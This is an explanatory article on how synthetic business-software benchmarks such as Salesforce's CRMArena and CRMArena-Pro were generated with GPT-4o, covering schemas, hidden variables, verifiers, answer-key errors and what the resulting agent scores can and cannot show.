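# Generating benchmark data with GPT-4o and domain experts: realism, difficulty and what the scores show

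## What a synthetic benchmark is and what its scores are meant to show

A synthetic benchmark is a test for AI systems in which a language model or another program wrote some or all of the data or questions. Researchers build such tests when the records a realistic test would need are private, as most business, medical and legal records are. The model that writes the data is called the *generator*. One well-documented example comes from Salesforce, which sells customer-service and sales software. For *CRMArena*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the records of a fictional shoe company, tested AI systems on them, and asked professionals who use this kind of software how realistic the company looked. In May 2025, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from customer service to sales and price quotes.

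### Benchmarks, agents and sandboxes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a classic benchmark: a problem that specifies what a system has to predict, a standard dataset split into training and test parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The system names the digit in each image, and its score is the share it gets right. They trace the format to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which in the late 1980s needed a way to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress.

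CRMArena uses a company's records instead of images, and the answer to a business question instead of a digit. CRM stands for customer relationship management, and a firm uses CRM software to store its customers' accounts, orders, complaints and messages. A typical question is which member of the support staff closed cases fastest over the past six months. The *answer key*, the list of answers that count as correct, contains that person's ID.

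A language model can't answer this from the question alone because the answer is in the database. The systems under test are therefore *agents*, language models that run in a loop with software they can operate. *CRMWeaver* (2025), a paper about training agents for these two benchmarks, describes this loop. At each step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and selects an action *a*ₜ based on the interaction history *c*ₜ. It has three tools, which run database queries, calculate dates and submit the final answer. For the question about support staff, an agent would work out the date six months back, query the cases closed since then, compare the average times and submit an ID. A mistake at any of these steps usually makes the answer wrong.

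Running an untested agent on a live customer database is risky, so agents are tested in a *sandbox*, a working copy of the software that is cut off from any real business. The Salesforce researchers loaded the generated records into an "Org", an organisation's account on the Salesforce product. Agents access the records through the product's programming interfaces. People can log in and browse the same records on the ordinary screens, which is how the professionals inspected them.

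### Why the records are synthetic

Huang and colleagues attribute the lack of realistic tests in this field largely to firms' concerns about data privacy. A customer database holds email addresses, phone numbers and order histories, as well as information a firm keeps from its competitors, such as internal performance figures and unpublished prices. CRMArena-Pro includes questions that test whether an agent will refuse to disclose this material, and Huang and colleagues name legal liability and reputational damage among the risks of ignoring confidentiality. A benchmark is of little use unless other researchers can open it and rerun the test, so publishing a real database as a benchmark would disclose all of this information. Deleting the names would not solve the problem, since the order histories and the text of the messages would remain.

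Privacy is the main reason for generating data, but there are others. A generator can produce records in bulk. CRMArena-Pro has 29,101 records for a company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers. The builders can also change the industry by changing the company description they give the generator. And they can decide facts in advance that a real firm may have no record of, such as whether a support agent broke a company rule during a particular chat, and use them to mark the answers.

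Practitioners have listed cases where the method fails. hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) names specialised documents such as legal filings and medical records, languages with little training text, high-stakes fields, and groups of users whom language models tend to misrepresent. It also names cases where nobody can verify that the samples are realistic, and recommends real data for those. That advice is hard to follow in business software, because firms cannot release the records that would show whether the synthetic ones are realistic. The CRMArena team got around this by asking people who know real records from their own jobs.

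### GPT-4o as the generator

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it matched the company's earlier GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, at twice the speed and half the price for developers. VentureBeat reported the launch price as $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At that price, 10,000 customer emails of 200 tokens each cost $30 to write, not counting the prompts. Huang and colleagues give cost efficiency as their only reason for choosing the model, though its quality must have mattered too. Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, gives the first GPT-4o a score of 128.8, the highest of any model up to then.

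By late 2026 GPT-4o is far behind newer models. On the same scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) about 162. GPT-4o had scored less than three points above GPT-4, which came out fourteen months earlier. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it reported that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the original version in the API, and OpenAI will shut down the last two versions there on January 14, 2027. After that, outside researchers will no longer be able to rerun the CRMArena pipeline with its original generator through the standard service. The records remain available, but they keep any strengths and quirks that came from using a 2024 model.

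### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Realism and difficulty are separate properties of a synthetic benchmark, though people who praise or criticise these benchmarks often talk as if the two went together. At least three other properties also matter.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Realism | How closely the generated data resembles the real data it stands for |
| Structural complexity | How many record types the test world has, and how densely they link to one another |
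| Difficulty | How often the systems under test fail |
| Item validity | Whether a single test item follows its specification and has a correct answer |
| Score validity | Whether a score supports the claim that someone draws from it |

Suppose the generator writes an email from a customer whose running shoes came in the wrong size. The return label won't print, the customer has a race on Sunday, and they work nights and would like a call after four. The email is highly realistic, and a support agent would recognise the situation. Suppose the question is "What is the customer's order number?" and the number is in the subject line. The item is valid because it has one right answer and the answer key contains it, but it is trivial because any system that can copy a string will pass.

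The database containing the email may be large and complex, but that doesn't make this question harder, because the answer depends only on the email. CRMArena, for example, models 16 types of record with an average of 1.31 dependencies each. A system that gets 98% on a thousand such questions has shown that it can find order numbers, but its score is almost no evidence of whether it could sort out this customer's return before Sunday.

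An unrealistic item can still be difficult. A stilted email that no customer would send can pose a hard question, such as whether a return is allowed under a policy with several exceptions, given four years of earlier orders. An item can also seem difficult only because its answer key is wrong. If the key lists the wrong order number, every system that reads the email correctly fails the item. A low pass rate is therefore weak evidence of difficulty until someone has checked the key.

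### How experts and the model share the work

A domain expert is someone who does the work the benchmark imitates, such as a support agent who uses the software every day. Experts are slower and more expensive than a model, and benchmark builders differ in which parts of the process they assign to experts.

In CRMArena, professionals with Salesforce experience helped pick nine tasks, GPT-4o wrote the records, and professionals then tried out the finished sandbox and rated its realism. This takes little expert time because nobody has to read every record, but it also means that the ratings concern the general look of the company. Someone who has worked through a handful of tasks can say whether the sandbox feels like a real support desk, but can't vouch for each of the benchmark's 1,170 questions.

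Other teams have the model draft the test items and ask experts to correct them one at a time. The experts can then focus on whether each item is valid, which is where their attention most helps the answer key. But each item adds to the expert time needed, and an expert who edits a draft may accept the model's choice of what to ask.

A model can also write questions from real documents, with people checking a sample of the questions. The documents are realistic because people wrote them for purposes other than the benchmark. But the model still writes the questions, and any errors outside the checked sample stay in the benchmark.

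### From a score to a claim

Statistically, a benchmark score is an estimate. For a system *f* and a test set *D* of questions *x*ᵢ with correct answers *y*ᵢ, Freiesleben and Zezulka write the measured error as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i, y_i)\in D} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where ℓ measures how far an answer is from the correct one. When the answer is an ID that either matches or does not, ℓ is 0 or 1 and the formula gives the share of questions the system fails. The quantity of interest is the expected error,

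$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

the average over the whole population from which the test questions came. The measured error is a good guide to the expected error under three conditions: the test data is independent of the system, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. CRMArena has 130 questions per task. If they were independent draws and a system passed half, the 95% margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

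The questions in a synthetic benchmark come from what GPT-4o writes for a given prompt and the filters keep, not from "the whole population". Adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of how a system performs in GPT-4o's version of a shoe company, but does not show how far that version is from a real one. The independence condition is also somewhat doubtful, since GPT-4o is one of the systems that Huang and colleagues test on CRMArena-Pro.

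Any claim that goes beyond the test's own population needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yield the inference I. They adopt the view, long established in educational and psychological testing, that validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score. On another view, which they consider complementary, the instrument itself is valid or not, for example because the trait it measures causes the score. On the view they adopt, we can judge whether CRMArena is valid only after stating what we want to conclude from it.

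In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) show that the same score can support one claim much better than another. If an AI system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, one person might conclude that it can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The score supports the first conclusion far better than the second. Similarly, a good CRMArena score is decent evidence that an agent can query a Salesforce database of similar shape, but much weaker evidence that it could run a firm's support desk. A score for correct final answers covers only the outcome an agent reaches. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, also from Salesforce, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) argue that a test of readiness for deployment should jointly assess that outcome, the path the agent takes, its operational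 viability and its compliance with policy.

NIST, the US standards agency, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* with draft guidance in January 2026. It recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says that these benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow an analogy from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who compares the steps from a score to a conclusion to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the whole inference can fail. For a synthetic benchmark, these steps can be reduced to four questions.

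1. Do the records resemble real ones? If they do not, an agent may succeed by relying on regularities that only the generator produces, or fail over oddities that no real firm would have.
2. Are the answers right? A wrong key penalises correct work, and it may favour systems that make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.
3. Is the test as hard as the work? Real records contain gaps, contradictions and half-finished entries. A generator that leaves them out will make agents look better than they are.
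4. Do scores carry over? The direct check is to run the same systems on the synthetic test and on real tasks, or on tests that people wrote, and to compare the results.

A good answer to the last question can partly make up for weak answers to the others. If a synthetic test ranks ten systems in the same order as real work does, it is useful for choosing among them, no matter how odd its emails look. How closely the test must match real work depends on the claim. The claim that agent A does better than agent B can hold even if the test is too easy, provided it is too easy for both in about the same way, but the claim that agent A completes 60% of support tasks requires the synthetic tasks to be as hard as the real ones.

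## Generating the records: schema, hidden variables and filters

The CRMArena pipeline builds a company from a name, a description of the business, a database schema, and the number of records wanted for each type. Huang and colleagues chose a shoe company because footwear firms sell a wide range of products and receive a wide range of complaints. They set the record counts to represent a mid-sized firm, with thousands of orders and hundreds of products and support cases over four years.

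### The schema and the order of generation

A schema lists the record types in a database, the fields in each type and the links between types. CRMArena's schema follows Service Cloud, the Salesforce product for customer support. It covers 16 record types, including customer accounts, products, orders, support cases, emails and knowledge articles (help pages that staff and customers consult). A link is a field that holds the ID of another record. A case describes one customer's problem and holds the IDs of the customer who reported it, the support agent who owns it and the order line it concerns. Because the schema comes from a commercial product, the shoe company's database has the same structure as a real firm's, whatever GPT-4o writes in the fields.

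CRMArena simplifies its data by linking every case directly to a product and a labelled issue. Without those links, an AI agent asked for the most common complaint about a product would have to read every case, which Huang and colleagues judged infeasible for the models of the time. They suggest removing the links as models improve.

The links also determine the order of work. An order line can't point to an order that doesn't exist yet, so GPT-4o writes each record type from the records it depends on. Products come before price-list entries, orders before order lines, and cases before the emails and chats about them. Salesforce has since built a commercial data generator on this research, and Salesforce's *eVerse* describes the general ordering rule. The generator checks that no chain of links loops back on itself, then uses a topological sort to put each record type after everything it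 refers to.

The commercial generator also has two kinds of parent record. With a "looping" parent, the program creates at least one child for every parent, or for every combination of parents. For example, each product needs a price in each price book. With a "sampling" parent, it creates children for only some parents. Most customers never complain, so the program picks a few contacts and writes cases for them. CRMArena's counts fit the looping pattern, since its database contains 22,000 price-list entries, which is exactly 500 products times 44 price books.

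### Hidden variables

A model can follow the schema and still write thousands of orders that are individually plausible but unrelated to each other. In real records, the same people appear repeatedly and behave consistently. To reproduce this, Huang and colleagues add latent variables, which are hidden properties that GPT-4o uses when it writes the visible records.

One hidden variable, ShoppingHabit, affects when each customer buys and what type of product they choose. The generator combines it with the product categories and a calendar of holiday sales. For example, a customer who replaces their running shoes every spring and buys gifts in the December sale would leave four years of orders that follow this pattern, although the finished database holds only dates, prices and product IDs.

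Skill determines whether one of the company's human support agents can solve a given case or has to transfer it to a colleague, and GPT-4o writes the emails and live chats to match. One CRMArena task is to find the agent who transferred the most or fewest cases. Huang and colleagues report that without Skill the data would lack the transfers this task needs.

A little arithmetic shows how such a variable leaves a trace after its removal. Suppose a support agent handles *n* cases and transfers each one with probability *p*, and *p* varies between agents with mean *p̄*. The number of transfers *T* then has variance

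$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = n\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) + n(n-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

If every staff member had the same transfer rate, the last term would be zero and any differences between them would be due to chance. CRMArena has 977 cases and 100 staff, or about ten cases each. If half the staff transferred 5% of their cases and the other half 30%, the variance in transfers per person would be 2.9, against 1.4 if everyone transferred 17.5%. These rates are hypothetical because Huang and colleagues publish none. Removing the Skill column leaves the extra variance in the case histories, where an AI agent can find it by counting each person's transfers.

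The published flow diagram includes further hidden variables, such as ComplaintHabit for customers and ResponseTime for staff. Huang and colleagues remove all the hidden variables before loading the records into Salesforce. Real companies don't have this information about their staff and customers, so including it would make the test unrealistic. It would also make the test easier, because an AI agent choosing who should handle a new case could look up each person's skill instead of having to work it out from past cases. The researchers keep the full version of the database for themselves and use it to compute the correct answers.

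This method works only as far as GPT-4o follows its instructions. If the hidden variable makes a support agent unable to solve a case but GPT-4o writes a chat in which the agent solves it, the chat contradicts the variable. The only content check that Huang and colleagues describe in detail covers product names, so it would not catch this contradiction.

### Batches, repeats and verifiers

GPT-4o returns the records in JSON, a text format that labels each value with its field name. A program can then check for missing fields and load the records into a database, which would be much harder with free prose.

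A model can write far fewer than 500 products in one response, so the pipeline asks for ten records at a time. The model has no memory of earlier requests and tends to write similar records each time. The pipeline therefore includes the records generated so far in the prompt and instructs GPT-4o not to repeat them.

That gets expensive as the list grows. For *N* records of *t* tokens each, written in batches of *b*, the earlier records alone add up to

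$$\frac{t\,N(N-b)}{2b}$$

input tokens. For 500 products of 100 tokens each, that is 1.2 million tokens, or about $6 at GPT-4o's launch price. It can't work for every record type, though. CRMArena contains 3,234 emails. At 200 tokens each, the last batch would need a prompt of some 645,000 tokens, and GPT-4o accepts 128,000. Huang and colleagues state the rule for all record types, so for the larger ones they must have shown the model a shorter list, perhaps only the emails about the same case. Any repeats outside that list would then depend on the next filter.

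The next filter is a program that deletes exact text duplicates. It runs only on fields and record types that matter to particular tasks, such as staff email addresses, where two identical entries could make a question ambiguous. It misses records that repeat the same content in different words, such as "The sole came off my trail shoes after two weeks" and "My trail runners lost their sole within a fortnight". Such near-duplicates rarely make an answer wrong, but they leave the company with fewer distinct records than its total count. Salesforce's commercial generator also removes records that are "too similar", but Salesforce does not publish the measure or cut-off it uses.

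Two verifiers then check the remaining records. The *format verifier* tests whether every record in a batch has all the fields its type requires. If one record fails, the pipeline discards all ten and requests a new batch. If each record independently has a 1% chance of missing a field, about 90% of batches pass, but at 5% only about 60% do. The format verifier doesn't check whether the values make sense, so it passes a case that closes before it opens, or an email to the wrong customer, as long as the required fields are present. The commercial generator adds fixed rules that compare each record with its parent records and their parents, which should catch many of these errors.

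The *content verifier*, also GPT-4o, checks only the records that specific tasks rely on. One task asks the AI agent to find a product that the customer names loosely, as in "the running shoes I purchased last year". GPT-4o first rewrites the exact product name as a vaguer one. The verifier then receives the vague name and a list of everything the customer has bought, and picks the product it thinks the name refers to. The pipeline keeps the entry only if the pick is correct. This filters out names that are too far from the original and names that could equally describe another purchase. The verifier seldom picks the right product by chance, because the average customer has about 36 order lines.

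The weakness is that the same model writes and checks the name. GPT-4o may correctly interpret its own odd paraphrase when a person would not, so the entry stays in. It may also fail on a name that a person would understand, and removing that entry affects the difficulty of the remaining test. Records that no task depends on, such as an ordinary email thread, get the format check and possibly nothing else.

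Huang and colleagues also checked the data by hand for demographic bias and personal information about real people. They found neither, but they don't report how many records they read.

### What CRMArena-Pro changed

For CRMArena-Pro, Huang and colleagues merged the Service Cloud schema with the schemas of Sales Cloud, which tracks deals, and Salesforce's software for configuring products, pricing them and writing quotes. The result has 25 record types and 21 latent variables. They ran the pipeline once for each of the two companies, and this time the company names and descriptions were also synthetic.

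| Record type | CRMArena | CRMArena-Pro, business customers | CRMArena-Pro, consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 212 | 212 |
| Contacts | 196 | 886 | 200 |
| Products | 500 | 51 | 51 |
| Price-list entries | 22,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Orders | 2,071 | 163 | 329 |
| Order lines | 7,100 | 689 | 1,649 |
| Support cases | 977 | 153 | 289 |
| Emails | 3,234 | 5,686 | 11,403 |
| Live-chat transcripts | 387 | 58 | 110 |
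| Phone-call transcripts | none | 4,033 | 6,796 |
| Sales opportunities | none | 1,170 | 2,292 |
| Knowledge articles | 45 | 194 | 110 |
| All types counted | about 36,700 | 29,101 | 54,569 |

(The CRMArena paper prints its order lines as "71,00", most likely a misplaced comma.)

The total number of records is a poor guide to what changed. The original shoe company had more records than the new business-to-business firm, but 60% of them were price-list entries. Emails, chats and call transcripts made up about a tenth of the original database and make up a third of each new one. CRMArena-Pro therefore depends much more on text written by GPT-4o, which the format verifier barely tests.

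The two new companies also differ in how many records of each type they have. The business-to-business firm has 101 customer accounts and 886 contacts, or about nine contacts per account, while the consumer firm has one contact per account. The business-to-business firm has 1,465 sales leads, compared with 222 at the consumer firm. They differ because whoever runs the pipeline sets the scale of each record type in advance.

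Selling also involves longer chains of records than support does. A lead may become an opportunity, then a quote, a contract and an order, with calls and emails along the way. Records that are plausible on their own can contradict each other, as when a salesperson agrees to a 10% discount on a call and the quote gives 15%. For CRMArena-Pro, Huang and colleagues extended the content verifier to look for such problems, using predefined rules and a language model to check logical consistency and plausibility. They don't report how many records it rejected, so its effect on the final data is unknown.

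### Building consistency in: a 2026 alternative

In both Salesforce benchmarks, records agree with each other to the extent that GPT-4o had the right earlier records in its prompt and used them. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a program that builds one master copy of a company, with its staff, customers, deals, calls and support tickets. The program starts from an industry, a company size, a business model, a list of the software the company uses, and a random seed, a number that fixes all the program's random choices. It then uses the master copy to produce the data that each of 66 business products would hold about the company. A sales call appears in the call-recording software with its transcript and in Salesforce as an activity linked to a deal, and the participants and time match because both entries come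 from the same record.

Ordinary code, not a language model, generates these records, so the same inputs and seed give the same company, byte for byte, on any machine. A random-number generator produces its numbers in a fixed sequence, and an edit to the code that added one draw near the start would shift every later value. Gruenbaum and colleagues therefore divide the program into 21 parts, each with its own sequence derived from the company seed. A change to how the program generates phone calls then can't alter who the customers are. In CRMArena, by contrast, slightly editing the prompt for products, or just running it again, could change every order, case and email that follows.

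The two methods also get their statistics from different sources. In CRMArena, GPT-4o and its prompt determine how many support cases are urgent. Gruenbaum and colleagues use a table of 13 targets, such as about half of tickets having normal priority and 8% being urgent. Seven targets come from industry statistics and operational experience, three describe only a general shape, such as a few customers accounting for most of the deals, and three are estimates without a source. The program explicitly creates relationships between fields, so larger customers open more tickets. This does the same job as a latent variable, but in code that anyone can inspect. If a target is wrong, the data will be wrong too, and the team's realism score won't reveal the error because it uses the same table.

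The program deliberately adds flaws to 3% of records, such as duplicates, empty fields and inconsistent spellings, because software that handles real business data has to cope with them. CRMArena's filters instead remove duplicates and reject incomplete records, which leaves a cleaner database than most firms have.

The code-based method gives up natural writing because its text comes from templates. In an early version, one large company had 74,167 lines of call transcript built from just 42 sentences. After revision, the same company had 19,794 distinct lines, and the most common still appeared 631 times. The team wrote a detector that looks for typical marks of machine-made data, including repeated sentences, numbered names and evenly spaced timestamps. It flagged 55.2% of records from the older version of the program and none from the revised one. Since the team revised the program until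 the detector flagged nothing, this result shows only that those known faults are gone. The team has not calibrated the detector on real company records because it can't obtain them.

A similar detector would be useful on GPT-4o's output, but it would need to look for near-repeats. A language model is unlikely to repeat one sentence 2,936 times, as the early templates did. It may still open hundreds of emails in nearly the same way, which CRMArena's exact matching would miss.

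### Running the pipeline again

Anyone can rerun the two Salesforce tests on the published records, but generating the companies afresh is harder and will soon be harder still. Both papers give exact versions for the models they tested, including GPT-4o (the August 2024 version in CRMArena and the November 2024 version in CRMArena-Pro), but they name the model that generated the data only as "gpt-4o". OpenAI could point that alias to a newer version at any time, so it doesn't identify the version used.

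OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", an API name for the GPT-4o version in its chat product, in February 2026. The August and November versions of GPT-4o still work in early December, but OpenAI announced on October 14 that it would shut them down in January. That is three months' notice, although its policy for generally available models is at least six. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown, but a university group that wants to repeat an experiment probably can't count on that.

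OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the 10,000 emails that cost $30 with GPT-4o would cost about $1, before any tokens the model uses for reasoning. Old code may need changes to run on some newer models. For example, GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model in the same family, doesn't accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is. Generating the company with a different model also changes the benchmark, so if AI agents score higher on the new version, the cause could be better agents or easier data.

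Even with the same version of GPT-4o, two runs would produce two different shoe companies. Gruenbaum and colleagues ran into this in a second generator, which uses a language model to design a database and ordinary code to fill it. The design step gives different results each time, so they save the accepted design and regenerate the data from that. In CRMArena, the language model is involved at nearly every step, and there is no comparable point at which to save the work and leave the rest to code. A team building a benchmark this way should therefore archive:

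- the exact model version, the dates of the requests, and settings such as temperature;
- the full prompts, including the earlier records that the pipeline inserted into them;
- the raw output, including batches that the verifiers rejected, since nobody can measure what a filter removed without them;
- the complete database with its latent variables, and the table that matches generated IDs to Salesforce IDs, which together allow others to recompute the answers;
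- the verifiers' code and the model's individual verdicts.

To tell whether quirks in CRMArena's emails are typical of GPT-4o or come from the benchmark's prompts, a researcher would need to compare them with GPT-4o emails written from different prompts. New emails for this comparison can be generated only while the model is still available.

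## Writing questions whose correct answers are known

CRMArena has 1,170 questions about its fictional company, 130 for each of nine tasks. For eight of the tasks, Huang and colleagues wrote question templates by hand, computed the answers with code, and used a language model only to vary the wording. For the ninth task, which is to answer questions from the company's help articles, a model wrote both the questions and the answers.

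### From a template to an answer key

The eight tasks share 14 templates. One concerns handle time, the time a support staff member takes to close a case. It has gaps for the period, a minimum number of cases, and a word such as "highest" or "lowest". In Huang and colleagues' published example, a program filled the gaps with February 2021, "more than 2" and "highest".

A function written for the task then computes the answer from the generated database. The answer depends on how the function defines handle time, and Huang and colleagues give their full definition in CRMArena-Pro. Handle time is the time from when a case opens to when it closes, and cases that moved between staff are left out. A case counts towards a person's minimum number of cases if it was first assigned to them, even if they later passed it on.

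Suppose three people worked that month:

- A received three cases and closed them in 18 hours on average.
- B received three, closed two in 12 hours on average, and passed the third to C.
- C received two, closed them in 21 hours on average, and closed B's old case 60 hours after it opened.

A system that counts closed cases would pick C, with three cases and an average of 34 hours. Under the definition, C received only two cases and is excluded, so the correct answer is A. The question is fair only because the systems under test also receive the policy on handle times.

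Salesforce gives every record a new 18-character ID when the researchers load it, so A's ID in the generated database doesn't identify A in the live system. The code then looks up A's Salesforce ID and stores it as the correct answer. Finally, a language model rewords the question so that systems don't see the same sentence dozens of times. The published rewording includes the phrase "determine the agent with the longest handle time" and keeps the month and the minimum number of cases.

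Some answers, such as whether a support agent broke company policy during a live chat, depend on the latent variables. Huang and colleagues can verify these answers only in the generated database, so the answer key records what the generator was told to write. If GPT-4o was told to include a policy violation but wrote a chat without one, a system that reads the chat correctly will lose the point. Handle times are less risky because anyone can recompute them from the dates in Salesforce.

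Computing answers with code also doesn't ensure that the questions are worth asking. CRMArena has 977 cases over four years, or about 20 a month, for 100 staff. If cases were assigned to staff at random, only about one month in ten would have anyone with more than two cases. In most of those months, only one person would qualify for a question about the longest or shortest handle time, so a system could answer correctly without calculating any handle times. The generated cases may be more concentrated, but a builder should check how many candidates each question leaves.

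### When a paraphrase changes the question

The code computes the answer before the model rewords the question, so a rewording that changes the meaning can make the answer key wrong. The paper by Huang and colleagues contains an example. The program's question was about the most common issue with a product called Flex Yoga Mat in the second quarter of 2023, but the reworded version is about the second quarter of 2021. Unless the same issue was the most common in both quarters, the benchmark marks a correct answer to the reworded question as wrong.

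This may be a misprint in the paper, and the benchmark may have the right year. Either way, the error is easy to catch because the program supplied the values for the gaps. A checker can extract the year, quarter, product, threshold and direction from the reworded question, convert them to a standard form so that "second quarter" equals "Q2", and compare them with the originals. If any value differs, the question is reworded again. Comparing the values is safer than recomputing the answer, since a wrong year can produce the right answer by chance.

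A similar slip appears in CRMArena-Pro, where a language model plays a user who reveals the request bit by bit. In one of the example conversations in this model's prompt, the instruction is to find the agent with the shortest handle time, but the user asks for the agent with the longest. Huang and colleagues read 20 conversations and found one error by the simulated user, an irrelevant reply to a complex question. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

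### What wrong keys do to the scores

Suppose a share *e* of the keys is wrong, and the wrong keys fall on questions at random. A system that truly answers a share *a* of the questions correctly will score

$$s = (1-e)\,a + e\,m,$$

where *m* is the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the system makes the same mistake as the key. For a perfect system, *a* is 1 and *m* is 0, so with 5% wrong keys it scores 95%. On CRMArena's 1,170 questions, it would lose about 58 points that it had earned.

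For two systems, the measured gap is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (1-e)(a_1 - a_2) + e\,(m_1 - m_2).$$

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a system with a true accuracy of 60% can outscore one with 61%. When neither system shares the key's mistakes, the gap only shrinks from 1 point to 0.95. But if the weaker system gives the key's wrong answer on 20% of the wrongly keyed questions and the stronger one never does, the weaker system scores 0.05 points higher. This would not take a great coincidence, since the weaker system gets 40% of questions wrong anyway and only half of its mistakes on the wrongly keyed questions would have to match the key. On CRMArena, a one-point gap is about 12 questions, while 58 questions have wrong keys.

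Error rates in published tests can be much higher than 5%. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two widely used tests in which a system turns a question into a database query. They found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in a subset of BIRD and in 76 of 121 items (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. Their broad definition of error includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. The Spider team had used language models to paraphrase its questions for clarity, and had corrected 45% of its examples in one round of checks and 5% in the next.

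Jin and Zhu then took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors, and tested 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. Other systems moved by as many as nine places. The rankings before and after the corrections had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the same order. The small sample is not the main reason for this difference, because the uncorrected 100 questions gave nearly the same ranking as the full test (a correlation of 0.85).

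The audit also contains a real case of *m* above zero. On two questions, the people who wrote the key had counted duplicate records. The system SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake, so it passed under the old key and failed under the corrected one.

People wrote the answer keys in those two tests, one query at a time. CRMArena's computed keys avoid slips of that kind, but an error in a template's code affects every question made from it. All 130 policy-violation questions, 11% of the benchmark, come from a single template. Dates are a likely source of errors. Jin and Zhu found four Spider queries with a date range that ended at midnight at the start of its last day, which dropped nearly all of that day's records. CRMArena's templates also allow a year combined with a season. The instructions to systems define winter as December 1 to the end of February but don't specify which December belongs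 to "winter 2021".

Jin and Zhu built an agent on OpenAI's o3 model to find errors. It receives a question and its answer key, runs up to 30 rounds of queries on the database to test the key piece by piece, and writes a report for human experts, who make the decision. The experts confirmed 83% of its objections on BIRD and 89% on Spider. The same approach would suit CRMArena, whose database anyone can query.

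### Questions with no answer

Real users sometimes ask about things that never happened. Huang and colleagues therefore include questions with a false premise, such as who transferred the most cases in a period with no transfers. The correct reply is "None". These questions make up 39 of the 130 items (30%) in five tasks: handle times, transfers, most common issues, product names and policy violations.

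A system that always replies "None" will therefore score 30% on each of those tasks without reading any records. Even if it scores nothing on the other four, its average over all nine tasks is 16.7%. GPT-4o mini got the same average in one of the setups tested.

The benchmark's setups differ in how the model operates the software. In the *Act* setup it writes database queries directly. In *ReAct* it also writes a line of reasoning before each one. In *function calling* it uses ready-made tools that the researchers wrote. Huang and colleagues publish total scores in one table and scores on the unanswerable questions in another, so a reader can work out how each system did on the other 91. These are some of the results for policy violations:

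| System and setup | All 130 questions | 39 unanswerable | 91 answerable (worked out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "None" | 30.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, function calling | 30.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Act | 30.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, function calling | 39.2% | 35.9% | 40.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, function calling | 41.5% | 56.4% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, Act | 0.0% | 74.4% | impossible |

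Claude 3.5 Sonnet found none of the actual violations. Its total score is only nine points below GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o answered about 41% of the answerable questions correctly. Of the 25 combinations of model and setup, 18 score 30% or less on this task, which is no better than a program that always gives the same one-word answer.

Other tasks show the same pattern. In the ReAct setup, Claude 3 Sonnet gave 171 correct answers across the five tasks, but 165 of them were "None", and it got 6 of the 455 answerable questions right. The instructions encourage this by telling systems to return "None" if they find no matching records, so an agent whose faulty query returns nothing will be right by accident whenever the question has no answer. CRMArena-Pro can also produce an accidental "None" because GPT-4o extracts the answer from the agent's final message and returns "None" if it finds no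 ID. A rambling reply without an ID can therefore count as a correct refusal.

The total of 0% in the last row of the table must be wrong. The system got 74.4% of the unanswerable questions right, which is 29 correct answers, so its total is at least 22.3%. Huang and colleagues give both scores for 80 combinations of system and task, and this is the only impossible pair. Salesforce's *CRMArena Leaderboard* repeats the zero, along with the 30.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 405B in the Act setup also has doubtful scores on policy violations, with a total of 30.0% and 0% on the unanswerable questions. These are possible if it answered exactly 39 of the other 91 questions correctly, but it more likely replied "None" throughout and the 0% should be 100%.

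The solution is to report scores on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, and to count how often a system replies "None" to a question that has an answer. The share of unanswerable questions then no longer affects the comparison.

### Exact answers for a whole company

In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) turn their code-built company, described earlier, into a benchmark. They generate questions from templates in code and compute every answer from the finished records, as CRMArena does for eight of its tasks, and they mostly add checks to that method.

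They check each fact by reading it through the same tools that the tested agents use. In one early question, the code matched phone calls to customers through an internal ID that the call software never shows users. The answer was correct, but no agent could have found it, so they rejected the question. CRMArena's policy violations would be hard to check this way because the fact behind the answer isn't in any visible field.

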